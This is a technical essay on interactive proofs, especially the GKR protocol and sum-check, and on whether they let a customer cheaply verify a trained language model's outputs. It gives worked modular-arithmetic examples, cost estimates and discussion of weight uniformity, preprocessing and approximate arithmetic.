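Capacity is the most that the weights can hold, and a network trained on ordinary text may hold less arbitrary information than that. Morris and colleagues found that such networks memorise until they are full, then memorise less about particular texts as they learn general patterns. The lower limit also depends on knowing the shortest encoding of the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Still, a language model recalls many names, dates and other details that no general rule would supply. If such details filled only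 1 per cent of the lowest capacity in the table, they would be 63 million bits, more than 30 times the limit.

### Generalisation bounds based on compression

Another line of research appears to show that large language models do have short descriptions. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One standard bound uses a code for models that somebody fixes before seeing the data. If the model's code has L bits and there are m independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

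true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where errors range from 0 to 1. A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than what we would know without it, for example if it puts the error below 1.4.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds of this kind for language models, with up to just over 800 million weights. It restricts training to a limited number of directions from the random starting weights, so the change in the weights takes fewer bits to store. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that these bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. It counts tokens instead of documents as data points, and its bounds cover models with up to 70 billion weights.

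The formula explains why counting tokens instead of documents helps, and why the result doesn't imply a succinct description. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion of them, and the 85 billion bits from lossless compression add 1.4 to the error, which makes the bound vacuous. With 15 trillion tokens as the data points, they add only 0.04. Tokens in a text are not independent, so a real bound needs a more careful formula, but the scale is similar. A description billions of bits long can therefore give a useful bound if it is short compared with the training data, whereas the GKR verifier needs a description that is short compared with the weights.

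### The training recipe as a description

A different kind of description is the recipe that produced the weights. The training code, random seed and data together determine W, provided that the recipe also fixes the order of every rounded addition. The code and seed are tiny compared with W, and some networks are trained without a dataset. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games and could in principle be reproduced from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed.

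The networks that memorised random tokens may have short recipes too. If software generated the tokens from a seed, the seed and the training code describe the weights, even though the weights hold 25 million bits of apparently random data. The lower limit from memorisation depends on the data being truly random, so it does not rule out this recipe. The counting argument and the compression results do not rule out a short recipe either.

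For a language model trained on text, however, the recipe is too long. Even if each of the 15 trillion tokens took only one bit, the data would be more than 100 times as long as W. Replacing the data with a name or a hash value would shorten the recipe, but the machine in the definition receives no copy of the data, so it couldn't rebuild W. If another network generated the data from a seed, the recipe would have to include that network's weights.

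AlphaZero's recipe is short enough, but it fails the condition on depth. The circuit that expands the string has to repeat the training, in which each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. For the 8-billion-weight language model, suppose each update uses 15 million tokens, so training takes a million updates. If running the network forwards and then backwards to compute each update takes 10,000 levels of gates, the training run has a depth of 10 billion, about 5,000 times the fourth power of the logarithm.

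Nobody has shown that a shallower circuit for a given training run is impossible. Theorists generally believe that some polynomial-time computations have no shallow circuits, but training may not be one of them. A shortcut that produced the final weights without computing the intermediate ones would make training much faster, so developers have had strong reasons to look for one.

ARC tentatively suggests that the best description of a network like AlphaZero may be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The series would start with the training recipe and end with the weights. A succinct description would have to be nearly as short as the recipe and expand into the weights in very few sequential steps, and no known description of a large trained network does both.

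### What a proof of the training run would give

The recipe could still help a verifier who is willing to check the larger claim that this code, run on these data with this seed, produced a network that gave output y on text x. The code is a short program and the data are part of the input, so the circuit is uniform and the GKR theorem applies. But the circuit is very large. Training takes about three times as much work per token as running the network, or 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in total, and the logarithm of that number is about 79. If we again take polylog(S) to be the square of the logarithm, the verifier needs 10<sup>10</sup> · 79², or about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, steps and must also read the 15 trillion tokens. Together, these are a tiny fraction of the work of training, but more than twice the 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations of the single run that the customer wanted to avoid.

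An interactive argument avoids the dependence on depth. In Kilian's protocol, as Chen and colleagues state it, the verifier's time is proportional to the length of the statement, with a factor that depends only on the security level. The statement can contain a hash of the data instead of the data. The prover shows that it knows data with this hash and that training on the data gives a network that outputs y on x. The verifier reads neither the data nor the weights, but the prover must prove a computation about 20 billion times as large as the run.

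Such a cryptographic proof of training would show a customer where the network came from, for example that the developer trained it only on the data that matched the hash. The proof could also establish a hash of W for later claims, so nobody would have to repeat the proof for each new text. But a customer who already has a trusted hash of W, and only wants to know whether that network produced y, does not need the proof.

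### A short digest of training

The recipe may contain useful information that is hard to extract from the weights. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* reports a question about this from Eric Neyman of ARC. Let x be the n² bits of training data and random choices, and let f(x) be the n-bit trained model. Some properties may depend only on f(x) but be easy to compute only when given x as well. Neyman asks whether we can always efficiently compute a digest of x, with length proportional to n, that also makes these properties easy to compute.

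Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let M be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder of b<sup>x</sup> after division by M, for a suitable base b. The property to compute is the remainder of c<sup>x</sup> after division by M, for any other base c that shares no factor with M. This is quick to compute from x but appears to be hard to compute from f(x) alone. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is nevertheless a good digest. With M = 15 and x = 1,000,003, this digest is 3, and 7<sup>3</sup> and 7<sup>x</sup> both leave remainder 13 after division by 15.

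For large primes, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or another of similar length that works, without factoring M. The example shows that a short digest of a process can exist even when nobody can produce it from a full record of the process. It would fail against a quantum computer, which could factor M efficiently.

Even if every training process had an easily computed digest, a verifier could not use it as a succinct description, because the question allows the digest to be about as long as the model. In the running example, that is on the order of 128 billion bits. A verifier without time to read the weights could not read a digest of that length, though such a digest could help researchers predict how a network will behave.

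## Finding the step of the proof that needs uniformity

Nobody knows a short description of a trained network's weights, but the GKR protocol needs such a description in only one step, where the verifier must learn two numbers about the wiring of each layer. The other steps work for any circuit of additions and multiplications. The version described here uses multilinear extensions. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) reduced the honest prover's time from an unspecified power of S to about S log S, and *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017) sets out the steps with a later simplification.

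### Encoding each layer

The circuit must be layered, meaning that every gate takes both inputs from the layer directly below. Layer 0 holds the output and layer D holds the input. Adding gates that only pass a value along can bring any circuit into this form. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, this at most squares the size and leaves the depth unchanged.

In a layer of 2<sup>s</sup> gates, each gate has an s-bit label. The table V<sub>i</sub> lists the values of the gates in layer i on the given input, and Ṽ<sub>i</sub> is its multilinear extension. The circuit and the input determine all these extensions, but the verifier can compute only Ṽ<sub>D</sub>, which encodes the input, without running part of the circuit.

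The prover first announces the outputs. The verifier treats them as a table and evaluates its extension at a random point z<sub>0</sub> to get a number v<sub>0</sub>. If any announced output is false, the equation Ṽ<sub>0</sub>(z<sub>0</sub>) = v<sub>0</sub> is almost certainly false too. The protocol then moves down the circuit one layer at a time, replacing each claim of the form Ṽ<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>) = v<sub>i</sub> with a claim of the same form about layer i + 1.

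### The sum that links two layers

To relate neighbouring layers, the protocol uses two wiring predicates. A<sub>i</sub>(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a of layer i adds gates b and c of layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. M<sub>i</sub>(a, b, c) does the same for multiplication. The value of gate a is then a sum over all pairs of labels b and c:

V<sub>i</sub>(a) = Σ [ A<sub>i</sub>(a, b, c) · (V<sub>i+1</sub>(b) + V<sub>i+1</sub>(c)) + M<sub>i</sub>(a, b, c) · V<sub>i+1</sub>(b) · V<sub>i+1</sub>(c) ]

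Only the pair that feeds gate a contributes anything. This looks like a clumsy way to write one addition or multiplication, but it remains true if we replace every table with its extension and the label a with any point z:

Ṽ<sub>i</sub>(z) = Σ [ Ã<sub>i</sub>(z, b, c) · (Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(b) + Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(c)) + M̃<sub>i</sub>(z, b, c) · Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(b) · Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(c) ]

Here b and c still run only over bit labels. Both sides are polynomials of degree at most one in each coordinate of z, and they agree whenever z is a label. Only one such polynomial can have given values on all the labels, so the two sides are equal for every z.

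For example, let four gates with values 1, 2, 3 and 4 feed two adding gates, whose values are 3 and 7. The extension of the upper layer is 3 + 4z. In the sum, 1 and 2 are multiplied by 1 − z, and 3 and 4 are multiplied by z, so the total is 3(1 − z) + 7z, which equals 3 + 4z. At z = 5, which is not a label, both forms give 23.

### Checking the sum

If layer i + 1 has 2<sup>20</sup> gates, about a million, the sum has 2<sup>40</sup> terms, far too many for the verifier to add. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's sum-check protocol leaves almost all of this work to the prover. Suppose P is a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each, and the prover claims that P's values at all 2<sup>m</sup> combinations of bits add up to v.

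1. The prover sends a polynomial P₁(t) in one variable. If the prover is honest, P₁(t) is the sum of P(t, b₂, …, b<sub>m</sub>) over all bits b₂ to b<sub>m</sub>.
2. The verifier checks that P₁(0) + P₁(1) = v, then chooses a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
3. The claim is now that the sum with its first variable fixed at r₁ equals P₁(r₁). The parties treat the remaining variables in the same way.
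4. After m rounds, the claim gives the value of P at the single point (r₁, …, r<sub>m</sub>), and the verifier evaluates P there to check it.

If v is false, the correct P₁ fails the check in step 2, so a cheating prover must send a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree on at most d points, so the new claim is also false unless the verifier happens to choose one of those points, which has probability at most d/|F|. Goldreich bounds the probability that a false claim survives all m rounds by md/|F|.

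For a layer of the circuit, P is the expression inside the sum, with z fixed at z<sub>i</sub>. It has 2s variables, where s is the number of bits in a label of layer i + 1, and degree at most 2 in each. With a million gates, this takes 40 rounds, and the prover sends three field elements in each. At the end, the verifier has two random points b\* and c\*, and needs four numbers to evaluate P there:

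- the values of the next layer, Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(b\*) and Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(c\*)
- the values of the wiring, Ã<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, b\*, c\*) and M̃<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, b\*, c\*)

### Reducing two claims to one

The verifier cannot compute the values of the next layer, so the prover supplies them and must then prove them. Proving them separately would double the number of claims at every layer, giving more than a million after 20 layers. The protocol avoids this by drawing a line through the two points, ℓ(t) = (1 − t)b\* + tc\*, so that ℓ(0) = b\* and ℓ(1) = c\*.

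The prover sends a polynomial q(t) of degree at most s, which should equal Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(ℓ(t)). The verifier uses q(0) and q(1) as the two values it needs, then picks a random t. The single claim for the next layer is that Ṽ<sub>i+1</sub>(ℓ(t)) = q(t). If q(0) or q(1) is false, q is the wrong polynomial and agrees with the right one at no more than s points, so the new claim is almost certainly false.

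After D layers, the remaining claim is about Ṽ<sub>D</sub>, the extension of the input. The verifier has the input, so it can evaluate Ṽ<sub>D</sub> at the required point itself, in about n steps. It accepts only if the claim is true.

A prover that starts from a false claim about the output therefore succeeds only if some layer turns a false claim into a true one. For one layer, the probability of this is at most 4s/|F| in the sum-check and s/|F| on the line. With the 5,000 layers of gates assumed for the running example, labels of s = 45 bits and a field of about 2<sup>61</sup> elements, the total probability is at most 5 × 45 × 5,000 / 2<sup>61</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.

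### The values that describe the wiring

Later rounds check the prover's values for the next layer, but nothing later in the protocol checks the two wiring values. The verifier must obtain these correctly before it can finish the sum-check. Thaler gives the verifier's total time, up to constant factors, as

n + D log S + T

where T is the time needed to evaluate the wiring extensions at one random point per layer. Only T depends on how regular the circuit is, and uniformity serves only to keep T small.

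Goldwasser and colleagues begin their proof with a "bare-bones" protocol in which an oracle gives the verifier the wiring values. Their theorem about this protocol holds for every Boolean circuit, uniform or not, and limits any cheating prover's chance of success to 1 per cent. They use uniformity only afterwards, to replace the oracle. The protocol for approximate arithmetic by Das and colleagues has the same structure, so the same step needs uniformity when numbers are rounded instead of exact.

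In a regular circuit, the verifier can compute the wiring values from a formula. In the adding tree, the binary labels of the two gates that feed gate a are the label of a followed by 0 and by 1. If a has s bits, the extension of this rule is

Ã(a, b, c) = (1 − b<sub>s+1</sub>) · c<sub>s+1</sub> · ∏ [ a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>c<sub>k</sub> + (1 − a<sub>k</sub>)(1 − b<sub>k</sub>)(1 − c<sub>k</sub>) ]

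where the product runs over k from 1 to s. In the tree for 1,048,576 numbers, the largest layer of adding gates has 524,288 gates with 19-bit labels, and the formula needs fewer than 100 multiplications.

Without a rule, the verifier would have to add one term for each gate. Vasudevan gives the number of operations as about the number of non-zero entries times the number of variables, which for this layer is 524,288 × 59, or about 31 million.

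Uniformity alone does not guarantee such a convenient formula. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that even checking whether two gates of a log-space uniform circuit are connected may take nearly as long as running the circuit. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) describes this problem in an earlier system that compiled ordinary programs into circuits. The compiler produced irregular wiring, so the verifier had to do a lot of work during set-up, which was worthwhile only when spread over many runs of the same computation.

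### A further proof about the program that writes the circuit

In the original solution, Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover supply the wiring values and prove that they are correct. For this second proof, they first construct a circuit for log-space computations whose wiring is easy to evaluate, because the method would be circular if the second proof needed wiring values that were just as hard to compute.

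A machine's configuration consists of the contents of its memory, its internal state and the positions of its reading heads. If the memory is proportional to log S, the number of configurations is at most a fixed power of S. We can record the machine's possible moves in a matrix with a 1 in row u and column v if it can go from configuration u to configuration v in at most one step. Squaring this matrix, with "or" in place of addition, gives the pairs that are at most two steps apart. Each further squaring doubles the number of steps, so twenty squarings cover more than a million.

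This circuit is shallow, and its wiring only rearranges parts of labels. For example, the gate labelled (u, v, w) multiplies the entries (u, w) and (w, v) of the previous matrix. The verifier can evaluate such a rule by itself, so the bare-bones protocol becomes a complete proof for any log-space computation.

For any log-space uniform circuit, a machine can compute a wiring value by going through the gate labels one at a time, running the circuit-writing program to see which gates are connected, and adding each term to a running total. This is also a log-space computation, because the machine stores only a few labels and the total. The prover sends the value and proves each of its bits with the special circuit.

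The verifier needs at most 2D such values. Repeating each subproof until its error is below 1/(200D) keeps their combined error to at most 1 per cent. The verifier's extra work is about D · polylog(S), which does not change the overall bound.

This remedy is why the theorem specifies log-space uniformity. If the program that writes the circuit were limited to polynomial time but not to logarithmic memory, its computation might have no shallow circuit, and checking the subproof could take the verifier more work than it saves. Vasudevan notes that the condition can be relaxed slightly, but not as far as polynomial-time uniformity.

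### Goldreich's universal circuit

*On the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of GKR* (Goldreich, 2017) removes the subproofs by replacing the circuit C with a universal circuit, which takes a description of C and an input x and computes C(x). The universal circuit evaluates C layer by layer. For each gate, it goes through all pairs of gates in the layer below and uses the description to select the pair that feeds that gate. This procedure is the same for every C, so the universal circuit has very regular wiring.

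However, the description of C is now part of the input. At the end of the protocol, the verifier would have to evaluate the extension of the whole description, which takes at least as long as reading it. Goldreich therefore adds a section to the circuit. This section constructs the description by applying the matrix-squaring method to the log-space program that writes C, so only x remains as input.

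A formula of polylogarithmic size describes the wiring of the combined circuit. The verifier turns this formula into a polynomial by replacing each NAND gate on inputs a and b with 1 − ab. This polynomial agrees with the wiring predicate on all labels but has a higher degree than the multilinear extension. Goldreich's version of the layer sum allows the higher degree and uses a larger field to keep the error small.

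The universal circuit simplifies the proof but would be a poor choice in practice. For a layer with a million gates, trying every pair for every gate means checking 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. This is still polynomial in the size of C, which is all the theorem requires of the prover.

### Proofs for computations with little memory

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, avoid the wiring predicate. In their proofs, the prover claims that a fixed polynomial-time algorithm with little memory gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one in t steps. The prover sends k − 1 intermediate configurations that divide the run into k stretches of t/k steps, and the parties repeat this on the shorter stretches.

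The division helps only if the verifier can check k stretches together with much less than k times the work of checking one. Reingold and colleagues achieve this with unambiguous proofs, in which an honest prover has essentially only one acceptable message at each point. If a prover sends any other message, the verifier catches it with probability at least one half, whatever the prover sends later.

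Goldreich gives the verifier's time as about n + s²n<sup>δ</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the algorithm's memory, which must be below √n, and δ is any positive constant. A smaller δ requires more rounds, but the number of rounds does not grow with n.

The weights must still be either part of the algorithm's program, where their size is hidden in the bound's constant, or part of the input, which the verifier must read and encode. The memory condition is also an obstacle for the running example. If each token has 65,536 bits of values between layers, as assumed earlier, a text of 2,048 tokens needs about 134 million bits. The term s² alone is then 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, hundreds of times the work of running the network.

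### A matrix from a network

Most of a network's computation is multiplying weight matrices by vectors. The smallest useful example has a 2 × 2 weight matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and an input vector x = (5, 6). All arithmetic is modulo 101. The correct output is y = Wx = (17, 39).

Label rows and columns by one bit each, so that W(0,0) = 1 and W(1,1) = 4. The extensions are

W̃(u, t) = 1 + 2u + t, x̃(t) = 5 + t and ỹ(u) = 17 + 22u

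and for every u,

ỹ(u) = W̃(u, 0) · x̃(0) + W̃(u, 1) · x̃(1)

This equation combines a layer of multiplications and a layer of additions. No wiring predicate appears in it, because the rule that column t of the matrix multiplies entry t of the vector is already built into the labels. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The prover announces y = (17, 39). The verifier chooses the row challenge u = 3 and computes ỹ(3) = 17 + 66 = 83.
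2. The prover sends the round polynomial g(t) = (7 + t)(5 + t) = 35 + 12t + t². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 35 + 48 = 83.
3. The verifier chooses the column challenge t = 4 and computes g(4) = 99.
4. The verifier evaluates W̃(3, 4) = 11 and x̃(4) = 9. Their product is 99, so it accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover announces y = (17, 40). The extension of this vector is 17 + 23u, so the claim at u = 3 is 86. The honest round polynomial sums to 83 and would fail the check, so the prover sends 35 + 15t + t², whose values at t = 0 and t = 1 sum to 35 + 51 = 86. At t = 4, this polynomial equals 111, or 10 modulo 101. The verifier still computes 11 · 9 = 99 and rejects.

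The prover's false claim could have passed by chance, because the two versions of y have the same extension at one value of u, and a false round polynomial can agree with the correct one at up to two values of t. The total chance of this is below 3/101, or about 3 per cent, and it would be negligible in a field of about 2<sup>61</sup> elements.

Larger layers work the same way. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 12-bit labels and 12 rounds of sum-check. For a text of 2,048 tokens, each value also gets a label for its token, and the verifier still evaluates the extension of each weight matrix at only one point. The products between tokens in attention follow similar rules, except that the network computes both factors.

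The remaining operations apply the same small circuit to many tokens or units at once. Thaler reports that the work a verifier does to evaluate the wiring of such a circuit is at most proportional to the size of one copy, and grows at most logarithmically with the number of copies. The verifier can therefore evaluate the architecture's wiring with little computation, provided the circuit keeps this repeated structure. All the irregularity is in the weights, which the verifier has to deal with when it needs a number such as W̃(3, 4).

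### Soundness without uniformity

The soundness argument requires W̃(3, 4) to be correct but does not depend on how the verifier obtained it. If the verifier computes the value from the true weights, the protocol rejects false outputs with the same probability whether the weights follow a rule, come from training or are chosen at random. Non-uniformity only slows the verifier, which has to work through the table when there is no rule for W.

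The value in the example is a weighted sum of all four entries:

W̃(3, 4) = 6 · 1 − 8 · 2 − 9 · 3 + 12 · 4 = 11

The multipliers 6, −8, −9 and 12 depend only on the point (3, 4). None of them is zero, so a verifier that skips an entry cannot compute the value. If the last weight were 5 instead of 4, the value would be 23. The same holds for an arbitrary table at almost every point of a large field.

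Because the value is a sum of this kind, the verifier can compute it without storing the table. Cormode and colleagues show that it can read the entries once, in any order, and keep only the point and a running total. Each entry takes a number of operations proportional to the logarithm of the table's length, or a constant number with methods that store more intermediate results. For the 8 billion weights in the running example, evaluating every matrix once takes at least 8 billion steps, which is about 800 times what the GKR bound seemed to imply but still far fewer than the run itself takes.

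A verifier that avoids this work by trusting the prover's value for W̃(3, 4) loses soundness. In the attempt to pass off y = (17, 40), the final check required W̃(3, 4) · 9 to equal 10 modulo 101. Since 46 · 9 = 414, which is 10 modulo 101, the prover could report the value as 46, and the verifier would accept a false output. It is therefore misleading to say that the protocol runs on a non-uniform network with the same small verifier, unless something guarantees the weight values.

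Using another sum-check to prove the value does not help either. W̃(3, 4) is a sum over the entries of W, so the parties could run the protocol on that sum, but at the end the verifier would need W̃ at a new random point. The original remedy avoids this problem because a log-space program generates the wiring, and the second proof can be about that program. For trained weights, the only known programs of this kind contain the table.

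### Weights as constants or as input

The verifier does the same work whether the weights are constants in the circuit or part of its input, even though the theorem applies only in the second case. Weights built in as constants make the circuit non-uniform, while moving them to the input leaves only the architecture in the circuit, so the family is uniform.

A circuit can include constants in several ways. A gate can multiply a value by a fixed coefficient, and W̃ then replaces the wiring extension in the layer sum. The circuit can also have one gate with the value 0 and another with the value 1, and connect each bit of a weight to one of them. The wiring predicate then contains a table of 128 billion bits. Finally, the weights can be constants in the bottom layer. Goldreich fills the unused places in this layer with zeros, so the final check takes time proportional to the input length alone.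 If weights fill those places instead, the check must include them.

If the weights are input, the bottom layer holds one long table with W in the first half and x in the second. In the small example, an additional bit s can mark the half, and the extension of the combined table, with x padded by zeros to the length of W, is

(1 − s) · W̃(u, t) + s · (1 − u) · x̃(t)

To evaluate this at a random point, the verifier has to evaluate W̃ there, just as before.

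| | Weights as constants | Weights as input |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit family | non-uniform | uniform |
| Length of the input | n | N + n |
| Evaluating constants and wiring | about N + D · polylog(S) | about D · polylog(S) |
| Final check on the input | about n | about N + n |
| Verifier's total | about N + n + D · polylog(S) | about N + n + D · polylog(S) |

Goldreich's universal circuit has the same trade-off. Its wiring is regular because the description of C is given as input, just as a network's architecture is regular when the weights are given as input. Goldreich could remove the description from the input because a log-space program generates it, but no such program generates a trained network's weights.

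It can therefore be correct to call the network uniform because its weights are input, but the theorem then guarantees the customer very little, since the n in its bound includes 8 billion weights as well as 2,048 tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a verifier with oracle access to the extension of its input needs only poly(D, log S) time, with no term for the input's length. For a network, this would remove the 8 billion steps, but someone must guarantee that the oracle's answers come from W, for example through a polynomial commitment. The verifier can also read W itself and compute the values before the proof begins, because the points it will need depend only on its private coin tosses.

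## Letting the verifier read every weight

The simplest way to give the verifier correct values for the weights is to let it read W and compute them. The weights then count as input, so the GKR theorem applies. This helps only when running the network takes much more work than reading its 8 billion weights.

### The saving for one token and for a batch

The verifier needs the extension of each weight matrix at one point, and computing this value takes almost the same work as running the network on one token. In the 2 × 2 example, the entries of W had the multipliers 6, −8, −9 and 12 at the point (3, 4). These are the products of each row multiplier (−2 and 3) with each column multiplier (−3 and 4). The verifier can therefore multiply W by the vector (−3, 4), which gives (5, 7), and then compute −2 · 5 + 3 · 7 = 11. The network also multiplies each weight matrix by a vector when it processes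 a token. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this first step takes 16.8 million multiplications, and the second step adds 4,096.

For a single token, the verifier therefore saves no computation. For a longer text, the network computes a new product with each matrix for every token, while the verifier still computes only one per matrix. If one of the verifier's multiplications takes k times as much computation as one of the network's, the verifier's saving on a text of n tokens can approach a factor of n/k.

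The network multiplies 16-bit numbers, while the verifier multiplies a 16-bit weight by a field element of about 61 bits. Splitting the field element into four 16-bit pieces turns this into four small multiplications with some additions and carries. The verifier can add up a whole row before reducing the total modulo the prime. The table uses a factor of ten as a cautious allowance for this extra work.

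| Tokens checked together | Operations to run the network | Verifier's work on the weights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | none; ten times as much work |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | none |
| 2,048 (one text) | 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about 200-fold |
| 2,048,000 (1,000 texts) | 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about 200,000-fold |

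The rest of the protocol hardly affects these figures. The earlier estimate of ten million steps used the square of the logarithm for polylog(S). Using the cube raises the estimate to about 460 million steps, still less than 1 per cent of the verifier's work on the weights.

A batch can combine texts from different customers, because the token's label is one of the coordinates in the proof. But the verifier gets no result until the batch is complete, and a single false output makes it reject the whole batch without identifying which text was wrong. The first row of the table covers a customer who wants every token checked before the next one appears.

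The proof also adds to the provider's work. With the S log S prover of Cormode and colleagues, proving the run on one text takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, ignoring constant factors, or 45 times as many as the run itself. Together, the two parties do more work than the customer would by repeating the run, so the proof makes sense only if the customer's computing power is much scarcer than the provider's.

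### Reading the weights once without storing them

The verifier also doesn't need to store 16 gigabytes. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) introduced interactive proofs for a verifier that sees its data once, as a stream, and keeps only a few numbers. The paper's example is a business that uploads its records to a cloud service and later wants to check the answers to its queries.

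The verifier can choose the point where it will evaluate the extension before the data arrive, because its own coin tosses determine that point. It can then keep the point secret while it updates its running total. For the 2 × 2 matrix and the point (3, 4), the total goes from 6 to −10, then to −37, and finally to 11.

One such number can replace a great deal of memory. Suppose someone reads out a long string of bits and then asks for the bit at some position. Without help, a listener has to store essentially the whole string to answer. If an untrusted prover stores the string instead, the listener needs memory and communication proportional only to the logarithm of the string's length.

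The verifier can also process changes to the weights. If weight i changes by δ, the verifier adds δ times that weight's multiplier to its total. A developer who retrains 1 per cent of a network's weights can therefore send only those changes, and the verifier can update its total with about 1 per cent of the original work, provided it has not yet used that total.

### Drawing the challenges before the input arrives

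The same observation lets the verifier finish its work on the weights before it knows the text. Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea for their theorem on non-uniform circuits, which divides the verifier's work into two phases:

1. In the offline phase, the verifier draws all its challenges for one future execution. It reads the circuit, computes the wiring values that these challenges will require, and stores the challenges and values privately. This takes time polynomial in S, and the stored data have length poly(D, log S).
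2. In the online phase, the input arrives and the parties run the usual protocol. The verifier reveals each stored challenge only when the protocol calls for it, and uses the stored values in its checks. This takes n · poly(D, log S) time.

Soundness does not change, because the prover sees the same thing as before, and each challenge is still uniformly random given everything the prover has seen so far.

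For a network with regular wiring, the offline phase amounts to one pass over W. Cormode and colleagues bound the stored data by about D log S field elements. In the running example, that is 225,000 numbers, or 1.8 megabytes, for each execution, ignoring constant factors. When the text arrives, the verifier needs only about ten million steps, as first estimated from the GKR bound.

However, preprocessing only lets the verifier do the work earlier; it doesn't reduce the total. The verifier can prepare many sets of challenges in one pass over the weights, but each set requires a separate multiplication for every weight. A thousand sets take about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, so the saving for each text of 2,048 tokens is still about 200-fold. At about 9,000 sets, the stored data would take up as much space as the weights.

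### Why each set of challenges works only once

The prover learns the challenges during the execution, and a prover that knows them in advance can prove anything. Suppose the verifier has used u = 3, t = 4 and the stored value 11 in one execution on the 2 × 2 example, and uses them again for a second. The prover announces the false output y = (17, 40), which failed in the earlier example. As before, the verifier computes ỹ(3) = 86, so the prover needs a polynomial g with g(0) + g(1) = 86. The prover also knows that the last check will require g(4) = 99. It sends

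g(t) = 80 + 26t + t²

Modulo 101, g(0) + g(1) = 80 + 107 = 187 = 86, and g(4) = 80 + 104 + 16 = 200 = 99. Every check succeeds, so the verifier accepts a false output. When the prover didn't know t, it could satisfy the first condition but had to guess to satisfy the second.

The verifier cannot safely reuse a set of challenges, even after an unfinished execution. Suppose the provider disconnects after learning only that u = 3, and the verifier starts again with the same challenges. The provider can now announce the false output y = (20, 41). Since −2 · 20 + 3 · 41 = 83, which is the value of the true extension at u = 3, the claim that the parties check next is true, and the provider can answer honestly from then on. Das and colleagues therefore require the verifier to discard its stored values after every execution, including one that either party abandons.

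A verifier that never reveals its secrets can reuse them. Cormode and colleagues point out that in a protocol with a single message, from the prover to the verifier, the prover learns nothing about the verifier's random choices unless it finds out whether the verifier accepted. A classic check by Freivalds has this form. For the 2 × 2 matrix, the verifier keeps the secret row multipliers (−2, 3) and their product with W, which is (7, 8). To check any claim that Wx = y, it tests whether

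−2y₁ + 3y₂ = 7x₁ + 8x₂

For x = (5, 6) and y = (17, 39), both sides equal 83. For a new input (1, 2) with output (5, 11), both equal 23. The probability that a false claim passes grows with each use but remains tiny in a large field. If the verifier ever rejects, it should draw new secrets, because the prover can learn something about the old ones from a rejection.

This check helps even with a single token. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. But the provider has to send the input and output of every weight matrix. If that comes to 40,000 numbers per layer, the total for 36 layers is about 1.4 million per token. The verifier must also compute everything between the matrices itself, including the attention products between tokens. Near the end of a 2,048-token text, those products take about 1.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> multiplications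 and additions per token, which limits the reduction in computation to about 13-fold.

### Proofs about approximate arithmetic

All these protocols assume exact arithmetic in a finite field, so they prove claims about a version of the network that works with integers. The protocol of Das and colleagues works with approximate complex numbers instead. It sets two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger number Δ, for the distance between the claimed output y and the exact output C(x):

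- If y is within Δ₀ of C(x), the verifier always accepts an honest proof.
- If y is more than Δ away from C(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does.

Between the thresholds, there is no guarantee either way.

One version of the protocol covers log-space uniform circuits. For a constant ε, its verifier takes (n + 1) · poly(D, log S, b) time, where b is the number of bits in each number. As in the exact protocol, n includes the weights if they are part of the input. A second version uses private preprocessing to cover any fixed circuit, uniform or not. Before the text arrives, the verifier computes the wiring values and what any constant inputs contribute to the final check. The weights can be those constants, so this version suits a trained network.

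The proof is difficult because an error over the complex numbers can shrink without disappearing. In a finite field, errors have no meaningful size, and a false claim almost always leads to another false claim. With approximate arithmetic, the verifier must tolerate small errors, so a cheating prover can try to reduce its error a little in each round until the verifier accepts it. Das and colleagues limit this by drawing the challenges from the unit circle. If a polynomial of degree d has maximum size M on the circle, its size at a random challenge is at most αM with probability at most about d · α<sup>1/d</sup>. For d = 2 and α = 1/10,000, this probability is 2 per cent.

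But a 2 per cent risk is far too high for a protocol with hundreds of thousands of rounds. To keep the total risk small, the analysis must allow for the error shrinking by a much larger factor in each round, and these factors multiply. Δ₀ must be small enough that an error of Δ is still detectable after the last round. The number of bits of precision therefore grows in proportion to the depth, up to logarithmic factors.

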